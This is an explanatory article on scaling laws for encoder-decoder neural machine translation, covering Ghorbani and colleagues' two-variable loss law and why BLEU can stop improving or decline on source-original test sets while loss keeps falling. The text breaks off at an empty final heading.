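# Scaling laws for neural machine translation and the mismatch between loss and BLEU

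## What did the Google study measure, and how?

Neural machine translation is automatic translation by a neural network trained on a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a network will perform from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. In 2021, eight researchers at Google, led by Behrooz Ghorbani, looked for a scaling law for translation. They published the full version of their work in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

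*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2022) reports that as translation models grow, their error in predicting reference translations falls along a smooth curve. The curve depends on how the growth is split between the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and the decoder, which generates the translation. But lower prediction error did not always come with better translations as measured by BLEU, the standard metric at the time. On one kind of test sentence, larger models kept improving at prediction while their BLEU scores stopped rising and then fell.

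Prediction error and BLEU are calculated on different texts, so the second finding is less odd than it first looks.

### Loss and BLEU

The study used encoder-decoder Transformers, which are neural networks built from stacked layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in a text draw on information from other positions. The models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 32,000. The encoder processes the whole source sentence and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The decoder generates the translation from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's output and the tokens already generated to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

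The study's measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, researchers take a test pair and run the decoder along the reference translation, feeding in the reference's own earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have preferred to write. They note the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the tokens:

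$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the reference. Suppose the source is "The dog sleeps", the reference is "Der Hund schläft", and the model gives the three German words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model that gave the last word a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.54.

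The study's models had losses of around 0.9 on English–German web text, which means they gave a typical reference token a probability of about 0.4. At that rate, a twenty-token reference sentence has a probability of roughly one in 66 million. The model will almost never write that exact sentence, but this isn't a problem, because most sentences have many good translations.

Producing a translation requires a further step, decoding, which uses the model's probabilities to choose tokens. The study decoded with beam search, which keeps a few high-probability partial translations, extends each with likely next tokens, discards all but the best few results, and repeats. When the candidates are complete, it returns the best one. Beam search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences, and its settings include the number of candidates to keep. Ghorbani and colleagues used the settings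 that worked best for a baseline model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, rather than tuning them for each model.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, compares the text that comes out of this process with the reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words (n-grams), it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. These shares are the n-gram precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$. BLEU is their geometric mean, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

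$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of. Take the reference "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa" and the output "Der Hund schläft auf der Couch". Four of the six words match, three of the five word pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the score comes to 0.51, or 51 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The two sentences mean the same thing. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this harshness.

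BLEURT is a later score meant to be less literal than BLEU. It comes from a neural model trained to predict human ratings by comparing an output with a reference, so it can in principle give credit for "Couch". Ghorbani and colleagues used it to check whether their BLEU results reflected translation quality or a quirk of BLEU.

Loss measures the probability that the model assigns to a text somebody else wrote, while BLEU and BLEURT score a text the model produced. Loss can therefore improve without a matching improvement in BLEU or BLEURT, even when all three are measured correctly. If a model raises the probability of that twenty-token reference from one in 66 million to one in 20 million, its loss drops from 0.90 to 0.84. That is a large gain by the standards of this study, but beam search may still return the same sentence as before.

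BLEU no longer determines which translation systems rank highest. The main public comparison of systems takes place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) rank the leading systems by human judgement. They used automatic scores, not including BLEU, to choose which systems the annotators would see. BLEU is still used as a baseline. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well automatic scores agree with people about which of two systems is better. BLEU scored 0.770, below the language model GPT-4.1 used as a judge (0.849) but above COMET-22, a trained neural metric (0.709).

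### Which side came first

In nearly every test pair, one side is original text and the other is its translation. The study's results depend heavily on whether the source or the target is the original.

Consider a model that translates from English into German. For a source-original pair, the test makers start from an English sentence found in the wild, say "They moved the meeting to Thursday", and pay a translator for a German version, "Sie haben das Treffen auf Donnerstag verlegt". The model sees natural English, and the reference is a translator's German. For a target-original pair they start from a German sentence, perhaps "Da ist guter Rat teuer" (literally "good advice is expensive there", an idiom for being at a loss). A translator turns it into English as "It is hard to know what to do". The model now receives the translator's English, and the reference is the original German idiom.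 (Both examples are invented.)

The idiom is harder to predict because nothing in "It is hard to know what to do" suggests expensive advice, and a good German translation could avoid it. Translated text tends to be plainer than text written directly in the language. Linguists call the features that distinguish it translationese, and Ghorbani and colleagues say such text often lacks the diversity and complexity of natural writing. They also contrast a translator who works almost word for word with one who treats each translation as a work of art, and suggest that a larger model may improve less on the literal translator's references.

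A source-original test set resembles ordinary use, where people want to translate text that someone wrote in the source language. A target-original set has more natural prose as its reference, but its input is translationese. WMT has settled on source-original sets. Kocmi and colleagues explain that all source texts in the 2025 evaluation were originally written in the source language, because translationese in the source can make the evaluation less accurate. Google's larger models lost BLEU on this kind of test set.

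### What language models had suggested

The expectations that the Google team brought to translation came from language models, which continue a text and usually have a decoder and no encoder. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of this type on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers; the trend was much cleaner without them. With enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of remaining parameters $N$:

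$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The scaling exponent, 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows. Doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 5%, and increasing it tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%. The constant $N_c$ has no fundamental meaning because its value depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens.

Two further results made this law convenient. First, the arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower one with 48, after an adjustment for their small difference in size. Second, when Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in step with the loss on text like the training data. Ghorbani and colleagues take this to mean that a new test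 set changes only the constant that multiplies the power law, not the exponent.

In the Google study, unlike in the earlier language-model work, the total parameter count alone did not predict the loss, and the choice of test set affected how quickly the loss fell as models grew. The language-model law also did not establish how much a given drop in loss helps a user, since loss was the main measure of performance in that work.

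### The experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues trained about 200 models. They kept the design of each layer fixed and changed only the number of layers, in three ways:

| What grows | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 2 to 64 | 6 | 193 million to 1.5 billion |
| Decoder only | 6 | 2 to 64 | 176 million to 1.7 billion |
| Both together | 2 to 64 | same as encoder | 92 million to 3.0 billion |

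The last column adds the paper's listed encoder and decoder sizes. The paper gives a somewhat wider range for the whole collection of models, from 80 million to 4 billion parameters. An encoder layer adds about 20 million parameters and a decoder layer about 25 million, because the decoder needs an extra attention component to use the encoder's output. The team could tell the two sides' effects apart because it grew one while holding the other at six layers. If it had only enlarged both together, a formula based on total size would have looked adequate.

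The researchers trained every model for 500,000 steps of 500,000 tokens each, close to the point where further training stops helping. This would have taken a single TPUv3, Google's AI chip of the time, 200 days for the smallest models and 2,700 for the largest, so the team spread the work over many chips. Because the loss varies slightly from step to step, they used the median over the last 50,000 steps as a model's final loss. They also repeated some runs from different random starting points and estimated that the final loss varies by about 0.003 by chance.

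The models translated between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. The training data came from Google's own crawl of the web and held about 2.2 billion sentence pairs for English–German and 781 million for English–Chinese. With a small corpus, the larger models might have run short of examples, and the curves would then have mixed the effect of model size with the effect of scarce data. However, web text contains an unknown amount of machine translation, which can appear on either side of a pair, so neither side of the training data is reliably natural text, whereas one side of each test set is.

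The test sets came from four domains: general web text, news, Wikipedia and patents. The news sentences are from WMT's public 2019 test set. The other sets are internal to Google and hold between 500 and 5,000 sentence pairs each. The team built them by sampling sentences at random and hiring professional translators. For English to German, the paper reports on ten sets. Six are source-original, three are target-original, and the patent set is mixed. The web and news domains have both source-original and target-original sets, so the two kinds can be compared on roughly the same subject matter. Wikipedia has only a source-original set in this direction.

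The study has two versions with the same title, and their figures are easy to confuse. In the September 2021 preprint, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) report on 95 models and only English–German, in both directions. The 200 models and the Chinese results appear only in the 2022 version. Outsiders cannot repeat either experiment exactly because the training data and most of the test sets are private, but the team released the translations from all its models.

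## How does loss depend on encoder size and decoder size?

If total size settled the matter, as it nearly did for language models, a translation model with a billion parameters would have about the same loss wherever those parameters sat. Ghorbani and colleagues checked this on the English-to-German models in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew. They fitted one curve to all of them:

$$L(N) = \alpha N^{-p} + L_\infty$$

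Here $N$ is the total number of non-embedding parameters, and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, the fitted value that loss approaches as models grow without limit. A model's reducible loss is its loss minus $L_\infty$.

On web text, the curve explained 78.8% of the variance in loss for the source-original test set and 96.8% for the target-original one. Its largest errors were 0.028 and 0.021, respectively, well above the variation of about 0.003 between repeat runs of the same model. The errors were systematic because adding a parameter to the decoder changed the loss by a different amount than adding one to the encoder. Models of equal total size could therefore have quite different losses, which a single curve could not match.

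### The two-variable law

The team's replacement gives each side its own term:

$$L(N_e, N_d) = \alpha\, N_e^{-p_e}\, N_d^{-p_d} + L_\infty$$

$N_e$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of non-embedding parameters in the encoder and the decoder. Each side has its own scaling exponent, $p_e$ or $p_d$. Doubling the encoder multiplies the reducible loss by $2^{-p_e}$, whatever the size of the decoder. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall level and depends on the units used to count parameters. In the 2021 preprint, Ghorbani and colleagues divided each size by that of a baseline model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. With this scaling, $\alpha$ is the baseline's reducible loss, which is the most that scaling up from the baseline could remove. They fitted all four constants separately for each test set, and the exponents differed between source-original and target-original sets.

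The new law explained 99.4% of the variance in loss on both web test sets, with largest errors of 0.006 and 0.009. Across all ten English-to-German test sets, it explained between 98.4% and 99.6%. The new law has four fitted parameters, one more than the old law, so it should fit somewhat better, and predicting the loss of models not used in the fit is a harder test.

### Predictions for models outside the fit

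Every model in the fit has six layers in its encoder, its decoder, or both, so the data cannot show how the effects of encoder size and decoder size combine. A formula that added an encoder term to a decoder term, instead of multiplying them, could fit these models equally well, but it would predict lower losses for models with both a large encoder and a large decoder.

The losses of symmetric models, which have equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers, distinguish between the two formulas. Ghorbani and colleagues used the already fitted multiplicative law to predict these losses, including that of a model 1.7 times the size of any in the fit. The predictions explained 99.8% of the variance on both web sets, with largest errors of 0.008 and 0.005. The largest gap between repeat runs of the same model also averaged about 0.008, which left little room for more accurate predictions.

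Next they drew ten model shapes at random, with 3 to 39 layers in the encoder and in the decoder. One had 39 encoder layers and 4 decoder layers, and another had 3 and 21. The correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.993 on the source-original web set and 0.999 on the target-original one. The largest errors were only 0.007 and 0.004, respectively, which matters because a correlation can be high even when every prediction is off by the same amount.

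All of these models have layers of the same width. To see whether that mattered, the team trained 22 symmetric models, scaling some in width at a fixed depth, some in depth with wide or narrow layers, and some in every dimension at once. Most had losses within 1–2% of the law's prediction. On a loss of 0.9 that is 0.01 to 0.02, several times the seed noise, so the law is only approximate when width changes. The deviations were larger for models below 100 million parameters. The team thinks that shape matters more in small models, and also points out that the formula fails there. As the encoder or decoder shrinks towards zero parameters, the predicted loss goes to infinity, whereas a model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4.

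### How to divide a parameter budget

Suppose there is room for $B$ parameters in total. The constants $\alpha$ and $L_\infty$ do not depend on how one divides them, so the task is to make $N_e^{-p_e} N_d^{-p_d}$ as small as possible while $N_e + N_d = B$. Taking the logarithm does not move the minimum. After a change of sign, the quantity to maximise is

$$p_e \ln N_e + p_d \ln (B - N_e)$$

At the maximum the derivative with respect to $N_e$ is zero:

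$$\frac{p_e}{N_e} - \frac{p_d}{B - N_e} = 0$$

Since $B - N_e$ is $N_d$, this gives

$$\frac{N_e}{N_d} = \frac{p_e}{p_d}$$

The encoder's share of the budget is therefore $p_e/(p_e+p_d)$, and the decoder gets the rest. Both logarithms curve downwards, so this is the only maximum. The ratio $p_e/N_e$ is the proportional drop in reducible loss from one more encoder parameter, and $p_d/N_d$ is the same for the decoder. At the best split, these ratios are equal, so adding a parameter to either side reduces the reducible loss by the same amount.

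For an example, take $p_e = 0.2$, $p_d = 0.3$ and a budget of 500 million parameters. These exponents are illustrative, not fitted values.

| Encoder | Decoder | Reducible loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 300 million | – |
| 225 million | 275 million | 0.3% higher |
| 300 million | 200 million | 4% higher |
| 400 million | 100 million | 21% higher |

Loss changes very little near the best split. Equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers give a split of roughly 225 to 275, because a decoder layer is somewhat larger, and this raises the loss by almost nothing. With their real exponents, Ghorbani and colleagues likewise found equal layers barely distinguishable from the optimum. A heavily lopsided split increases the loss more. If the best split had a reducible loss of 0.10, the 400-to-100 split would have 0.121.

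With the same exponents, doubling only the encoder cuts the reducible loss by 13%, doubling only the decoder cuts it by 19%, and doubling both cuts it by 29%. A larger decoder exponent therefore doesn't justify putting every new parameter in the decoder. When the encoder and decoder grow in proportion, the reducible loss falls with the sum of their exponents, here 0.5, but when only one grows, it falls with that one's exponent alone.

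When the ratio of encoder size to decoder size is fixed, the two-variable law reduces to a law in total size alone. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) is about predicting movement in traffic, not translation. It starts from the two-variable law but then uses total size, because its models have as many encoder layers as decoder layers.

### Why practitioners build deep encoders anyway

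The decoder exponent was larger than the encoder exponent on every test set and in all four translation directions, so for a given budget the decoder should be larger than the encoder. Ghorbani and colleagues note that many practitioners make the encoder larger instead, for speed.

The encoder processes the whole source sentence in one pass, but the decoder runs again for every token it generates, so extra decoder layers slow translation much more than extra encoder layers do. In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) found that an English-to-French model with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer scored 42.04 BLEU, against 41.98 for a model with six of each, and translated single sentences 2.8 times as fast. Encoder depth mattered, since an English-to-German model with six encoder layers and one decoder layer scored about one BLEU point lower than the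 six-six model. *The Sockeye 2 Neural Machine Translation Toolkit at AMTA 2020* (2020) reports a similar result for Finnish and English in both directions, where a model with twenty encoder layers and two decoder layers beat the six-six model on BLEU and took roughly half the time.

The two-variable law predicts that this trade should raise loss substantially. With Google's layer sizes, a twelve-one model and a six-six model both have about 277 million parameters, but the illustrative exponents give the twelve-one model 49% more reducible loss, although a one-layer decoder lies just outside the range that the team fitted. The results are compatible because the speed studies compared BLEU while the law predicts loss, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that encoder-heavy models had better BLEU at the same loss. The training data may also have helped, since Kasai and colleagues trained their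 models on another translation model's output instead of human translations, and such output is probably easier for a small decoder to imitate.

The practice has carried over to general-purpose language models. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) pairs a 9-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder, both adapted from Google's Gemma 2 models. The combined model responds about as quickly as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It scores 60.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 46.8 for a version whose encoder and decoder each have 2 billion parameters.

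### The amount of training data

The two-variable law assumes plentiful training text. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, varied the amount, from 500,000 English–German sentence pairs to 512 million. For a given model, the loss followed

$$L(D) = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{D} + C\right)^{p}$$

where $D$ is the number of sentence pairs in millions and $C$ is a constant that shrinks as the model grows. While $1/D$ is much larger than $C$, data is the bottleneck and a larger model hardly helps. Once $1/D$ is much smaller than $C$, model size is the bottleneck and more data hardly helps. The changeover comes around $D = 1/C$. For a model with about 300 million parameters the fitted $C$ was 0.057, which puts the changeover near 18 million pairs, far below the 2.2 billion of the size experiments. If the formula holds that far out, unlimited data would have lowered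 such a model's loss by only another 0.2%, so the earlier team was right to treat data as no constraint at this size.

The model's shape affected only $C$. Five models whose encoders and decoders had between 2 and 28 layers shared the same $\alpha$ and $p$, so a lopsided model improves with additional data at the same rate as a balanced one but runs out of capacity at a different point. Bansal and colleagues then replaced $C$ with an expression from the two-variable law, keeping the published exponents and floor. The joint formula accurately predicted the losses of a model with six encoder layers and two decoder layers that was held out of the fit. This is good evidence for the law, but it is not fully independent, because the two teams share several members and both used Google's in-house data.

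The exponent $p$ stayed between about 0.28 and 0.30 when the researchers changed the architecture, filtered out bad sentence pairs, or scrambled some of the text.

### Machine-translated training data

The pattern did not hold for synthetic training data. A common way to get more training pairs is back-translation, in which a model translates natural text in the target language into the source language. Ghorbani and colleagues collected German web documents, screened them to exclude machine-generated text, and translated them into English with a 380-million-parameter model. This gave them about as many pairs as before, and they repeated the size experiment with the new data.

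Training loss kept falling as models grew. On every test set, loss fell until models reached about 400 million parameters, then rose. The two-variable law cannot describe this rise with positive exponents, because its predicted loss can only fall as a model grows.

The paper suggests that the turning point reflects the capacity of the model that generated the data. If so, back-translated text would help a large model only when a model of similar capacity had produced it. The paper does not test this, and its only evidence is that one threshold happens to be close to the capacity of one data-generating model. The obvious test would be to repeat the study with generators of several sizes and see whether the turning point moves.

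Bansal and colleagues generated back-translated data with four models, which had from two to 64 encoder layers, and trained a model with six encoder and six decoder layers on increasing amounts of it. The exponent $p$ was about 0.19, compared with about 0.28 for ordinary sentence pairs. When data is the bottleneck, cutting the loss by a tenth therefore takes about 1.7 times as much data instead of 1.5 times. Using a larger model to generate the data improved $\alpha$ and $C$ but did not change $p$. Because the size of the model trained on this data was fixed, the experiment does not test whether a better generator would let larger models keep improving.

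Ghorbani and colleagues also tried forward translation, in which a 327-million-parameter model translated natural English documents into German to create the training data. Even the smallest models trained on this data reached a loss of roughly 0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 85% for a typical token. The models also showed signs of overfitting, fitting the training text at the expense of new text. Machine-written German is evidently very easy to predict, so larger models have little more to learn from it.

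### One stack or two

Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the two-variable behaviour comes from the encoder-decoder architecture or from the translation task. One way to test this is to keep the task and change the architecture. Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained language models with a single stack of layers to translate, feeding them the source and target sentences as one sequence, in *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*.

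The gaps between architectures narrowed as models grew. The best single-stack designs, which let every source token draw on the whole source sentence as an encoder does, eventually performed about as well as encoder-decoder models. Designs that read the source only from left to right did worse, and those that also had to predict the source sentence did worst. This suggests that an encoder's advantage comes largely from its access to the whole source, more than from having separate parameters. Encoder-decoder models generally still needed less computation for the same quality. Zhang and colleagues scaled the encoder and decoder together, so they needed only a one-variable law. On English–French, their exponents hardly depended on which side of the test set was original. The Google web-data results differed, possibly because they came from a much larger training set.

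Most general-purpose language models now use only a decoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, compared the two designs at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters and found similar scaling exponents. At equal size, decoder-only models had lower loss but needed about twice the computation to train. With the same computation, they still had slightly lower loss for most training budgets. After both kinds were trained on examples of following instructions, the encoder-decoder models caught up on practical tasks and ran faster. Part of the early gap may come from the training method, because the encoder-decoder models learned to predict only the second half of each text and so had half as many tokens to learn from.

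The same problem is more severe in *Block-Based Double Decoders* by Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026). At 100 million parameters, their largest model size, a standard encoder-decoder had a loss about 0.7 higher than a decoder-only model, a very large gap by the standards of the translation work. They attribute this to a sparse training signal, because they trained the encoder-decoder to fill in missing stretches of text, which make up only about 15% of the tokens. A modified two-stack model that learned from every token came within about 0.2 of the decoder-only model's loss.

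None of these comparisons can show whether $p_d > p_e$ holds outside translation, because none varied encoder and decoder size separately. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) did vary the split, but in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel, here in blocks of 4 to 32, instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across about 1,700 models, the encoder-decoder version beat the decoder-only version at every block size. With blocks of 32, it needed 7.8 times the training computation of an ordinary left-to-right model, compared with 9.6 times for the decoder-only version. The best decoder depth depended only on block size, not on model size or training budget.

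## When does lower loss stop bringing better translations, and why?

The two-variable law fits both kinds of test set, but the reducible loss gets close to zero at a much smaller model size on source-original sets. Ghorbani and colleagues estimate that their six-six baseline model would have to grow to 2.5 times its size, or about 690 million parameters, for its reducible loss to drop below 0.05 on every source-original set. For every target-original set, it would have to grow to 11 times its size, or about 3 billion parameters, which is roughly the size of their model with 64 layers on each side.

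The difference comes largely from the exponents. Growing both sides by a factor $k$ multiplies the reducible loss by $k^{-(p_e+p_d)}$. Suppose that it starts at 0.10 on two test sets. Halving it takes 2.5-fold growth if the exponents add up to 0.76, and 11-fold growth if they add up to 0.29. (These values are illustrative, and the real starting points also differ between test sets.)

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that growing a model beyond a few hundred million parameters brings no gain on source-original data. They suggest that a model needs less capacity to predict the plainer language of translations. But translated text doesn't always have the lower loss. On one pair of web test sets, the ten randomly shaped models had losses of roughly 0.90 to 1.00 on the source-original set and 0.84 to 0.92 on the target-original one. On news, the source-original set had the lower loss. On all the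 source-original sets, models get close to their lowest achievable loss at a fairly small size, whether that loss is high or low.

### BLEU rises on one kind of test set and falls on the other

On target-original sets, BLEU rises as loss falls. For large, well-trained models the relationship is close to a power law:

$$\text{BLEU} = c\,L^{-p}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, including the irreducible part, and $c$ and $p$ are positive fitted constants. If $p$ were 2, for example, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.85 would raise BLEU by 12%, such as from 30 to 33.6. The loss cannot fall below $L_\infty$, so under the formula BLEU cannot exceed $c\,L_\infty^{-p}$. Models early in training often deviate from the curve.

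On source-original sets, larger models still have lower loss, but beyond a certain size their BLEU scores decline. The paper's abstract says only that BLEU "stops improving", but the body describes the decline.

The largest models' lower BLEU scores don't seem to come from overtraining, that is, from fitting the training data too closely late in training. Ghorbani and colleagues scored the models at many points during training, and the largest models were below the mid-sized ones throughout, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap. BLEURT scores followed the same pattern as BLEU on both kinds of test set.

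The evidence has several limits. The published BLEU and BLEURT curves cover only English–German and German–English, although the loss results also include Chinese. The paper reports no human ratings, so it cannot show whether readers would have found the largest models' translations worse. The team measured how much loss varies between repeat runs but did not report the same for BLEU. The decline is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears on several test sets and in both directions. Every model also used beam search settings tuned for the baseline, with four candidates and a length normalisation of 1.0. Length normalisation offsets the advantage that short translations get from having fewer probabilities to multiply.

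At equal loss on target-original sets, models with enlarged encoders have higher BLEU than models with enlarged decoders. Their fitted $p$ is also larger, so their BLEU rises faster as loss falls. In the decoder experiments, models with only two, four or six decoder layers have BLEU above the fitted curve. The team does not determine whether the cause is beam search or the architecture.

One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that a large decoder uses the reference's earlier words as clues to the translator's style. That would lower the loss but not improve BLEU, because the decoder does not have those words when it generates a translation.

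### Translationese in the references

On source-original sets the references are translationese, so a system that writes more natural German may match them less often. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied this problem on the WMT 2019 English–German news set, which the Google study also used. (Freitag is an author of both papers.) They asked linguists to paraphrase the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning, and scored three systems against both the standard references and the paraphrases. One system learned only from ordinary sentence pairs. The other two also used natural German text, one through back-translation and the other through automatic post-editing, in which a second model rewrites the output to make it more natural.

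| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Human raters preferred both systems that used natural German to the plain system, but BLEU with the standard references ranked them below it. With the paraphrases, BLEU ranked both above the plain system, though only by margins of 0.2 points. Part of the reason is that BLEU counts token sequences that match the references. When Freitag and colleagues examined the system that won the 2019 evaluation, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. The top matches with the paraphrases were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

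In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) produced the same effect on purpose. They used a classifier to tag training sentences as natural or translated, which let them steer a model's style at test time. Steering it towards translationese raised BLEU but lowered human ratings.

*On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) offers the closest parallel to the Google result that includes human ratings. It compares a system trained on ordinary sentence pairs with one also trained on back-translated text. On source-original English–German sentences, back-translation lowered BLEU from 33.7 to 32.3, even though the average rating from professional translators rose from −0.18 to −0.05, on a scale adjusted for how strict each rater was. On target-original sentences, the ratings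 rose by a similar amount, and BLEU rose from 31.3 to 38.9.

To find out why, Edunov and colleagues trained one language model on each system's output and measured both models' perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on German written by people. On translated German, perplexity was nearly equal, at 37.2 without back-translation and 36.8 with it, but on natural German it fell from 82.2 to 57.4. Back-translation had made the output more like natural German without making it less like translated German. This would explain a flat BLEU score better than a falling one.

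Whether BLEU rises or falls by a point can also depend on who wrote the references. When Edunov and colleagues scored the same source-original translations against WMT's own references, written by other translators, back-translation raised BLEU from 28.7 to 29.9 instead of lowering it.

BLEURT compares the output with the same references as BLEU, so their agreement does not rule out a problem with those references. BERTScore, another score based on a neural network, also fell in Edunov and colleagues' source-original comparison, from 0.849 to 0.843, while the human ratings rose. Freitag and colleagues found that paraphrased references raised the rank correlation with human judgements of 22 systems from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore and from 0.72 to 0.79 for BLEU. Neither team tested BLEURT, but it could easily have the same weakness.

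None of these studies varied model size. Reference style can explain the Google result only if the largest models write more natural German than the mid-sized ones, which Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure. This is plausible, since the same models kept getting better at predicting natural German on the target-original sets. But a larger model might also learn that natural English is usually paired with a translator's German, which would pull its output towards the references.

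### How a better model can match fewer references

Loss and BLEU use the same references. If a larger model only moved probability from translationese to natural German, its loss on source-original sets would rise, but in the Google study it fell. Reference style therefore cannot explain by itself why loss and BLEU diverge, and has to contribute through the choice of which translation to output.

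An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose translators render a phrase with wording A 60% of the time and wording B 40% of the time. Both are correct, but a German writer would naturally use B.

| | Share of references | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Probability of B | 40% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Probability of anything else | 0% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
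| Loss | | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Output | | A | B |
| References matched | | 60% | 40% |

With each wording weighted by its share of the references, the small model's loss is $-(0.6\ln 0.45 + 0.4\ln 0.20) = 1.12$ and the large model's is $-(0.6\ln 0.42 + 0.4\ln 0.48) = 0.81$. The large model assigns less probability to wordings that no translator uses, and it no longer gives B too little. But B is now its most probable wording, so it outputs B every time and matches fewer references than the small model.

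If each model instead picked a wording at random according to its probabilities, the small model would match 35% of the references and the large model 44%. The large model is better overall and does worse only because decoding keeps only the top choice.

This effect has a limit. A perfect model would give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.67. Any model that ranks B above A has a loss of more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so a model with a lower loss must output A. But the margin is only 0.02, or 0.001 per token when averaged over a sentence of 20 tokens. A model with a reducible loss of 0.05 per token could still make many such reversals.

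### What beam search returns

The most probable wording in the toy case is at least correct, but the most probable translation of a whole sentence often is not. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search method that always finds a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

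In a test on 2,169 English–German sentences, exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation, returned an empty translation for 51.8% of them. This happens because many good variants of a long translation share the probability, while there is only one empty translation. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, partly because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

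This could explain the Google result if beam search came closer to these bad translations as models grew. Stahlberg and Byrne's evidence is mixed. With a larger Transformer, beam search missed the most probable translation less often, for 32.1% of sentences. But that translation was also empty less often, for 25.8% of sentences, and the model had the best BLEU score of the four they compared, 31.7.

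Google's length normalisation also makes very short outputs an unlikely explanation. When Stahlberg and Byrne normalised for length, on about half of their test set, exact search no longer hurt translation quality, scoring 36.4 BLEU against 36.3 for beam search.

The decoding settings may still have smaller effects. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU for an English–German Transformer peaks when the search keeps ten candidates, then falls with more because the translations become too short. The best settings for the Google baseline may not be best for a model ten times its size.

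Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, raise a more general objection to seeking the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from a model's probabilities. For news in English and German, the samples together covered only 7–9% of the total probability on average, and they included the beam search output for fewer than half of the sentences. The single translation scored with BLEU may therefore be one that has a low probability under the model. In a separate comparison on held-out training data, the samples were closer to human translations in length and word choice than the beam search output was. Eikema and Aziz argue that a model's probabilities can be good overall even when its top translation is poor.

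One proposed alternative to beam search is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The version tested samples a set of translations, compares each one with the others, and returns the one most similar to the rest on average. The evaluation used METEOR, which measures overlap with the reference and gives credit for synonyms. With 30 samples, this method beat beam search from English into Nepali, 34.9 to 31.3, but lost from English into German on the news test, 31.5 to 34.9. These results therefore do not show that beam search was limiting English–German models, although more samples might have narrowed the gap.

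Another problem with any explanation based on search alone is that the same Google models, with the same beam settings, kept gaining BLEU on target-original sets. If search was hurting the large models, it must have hurt them there too, unless something about the source-original sentences made the models more vulnerable. Large gains in prediction could have hidden the harm on the target-original sets.

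### Small gains near the floor

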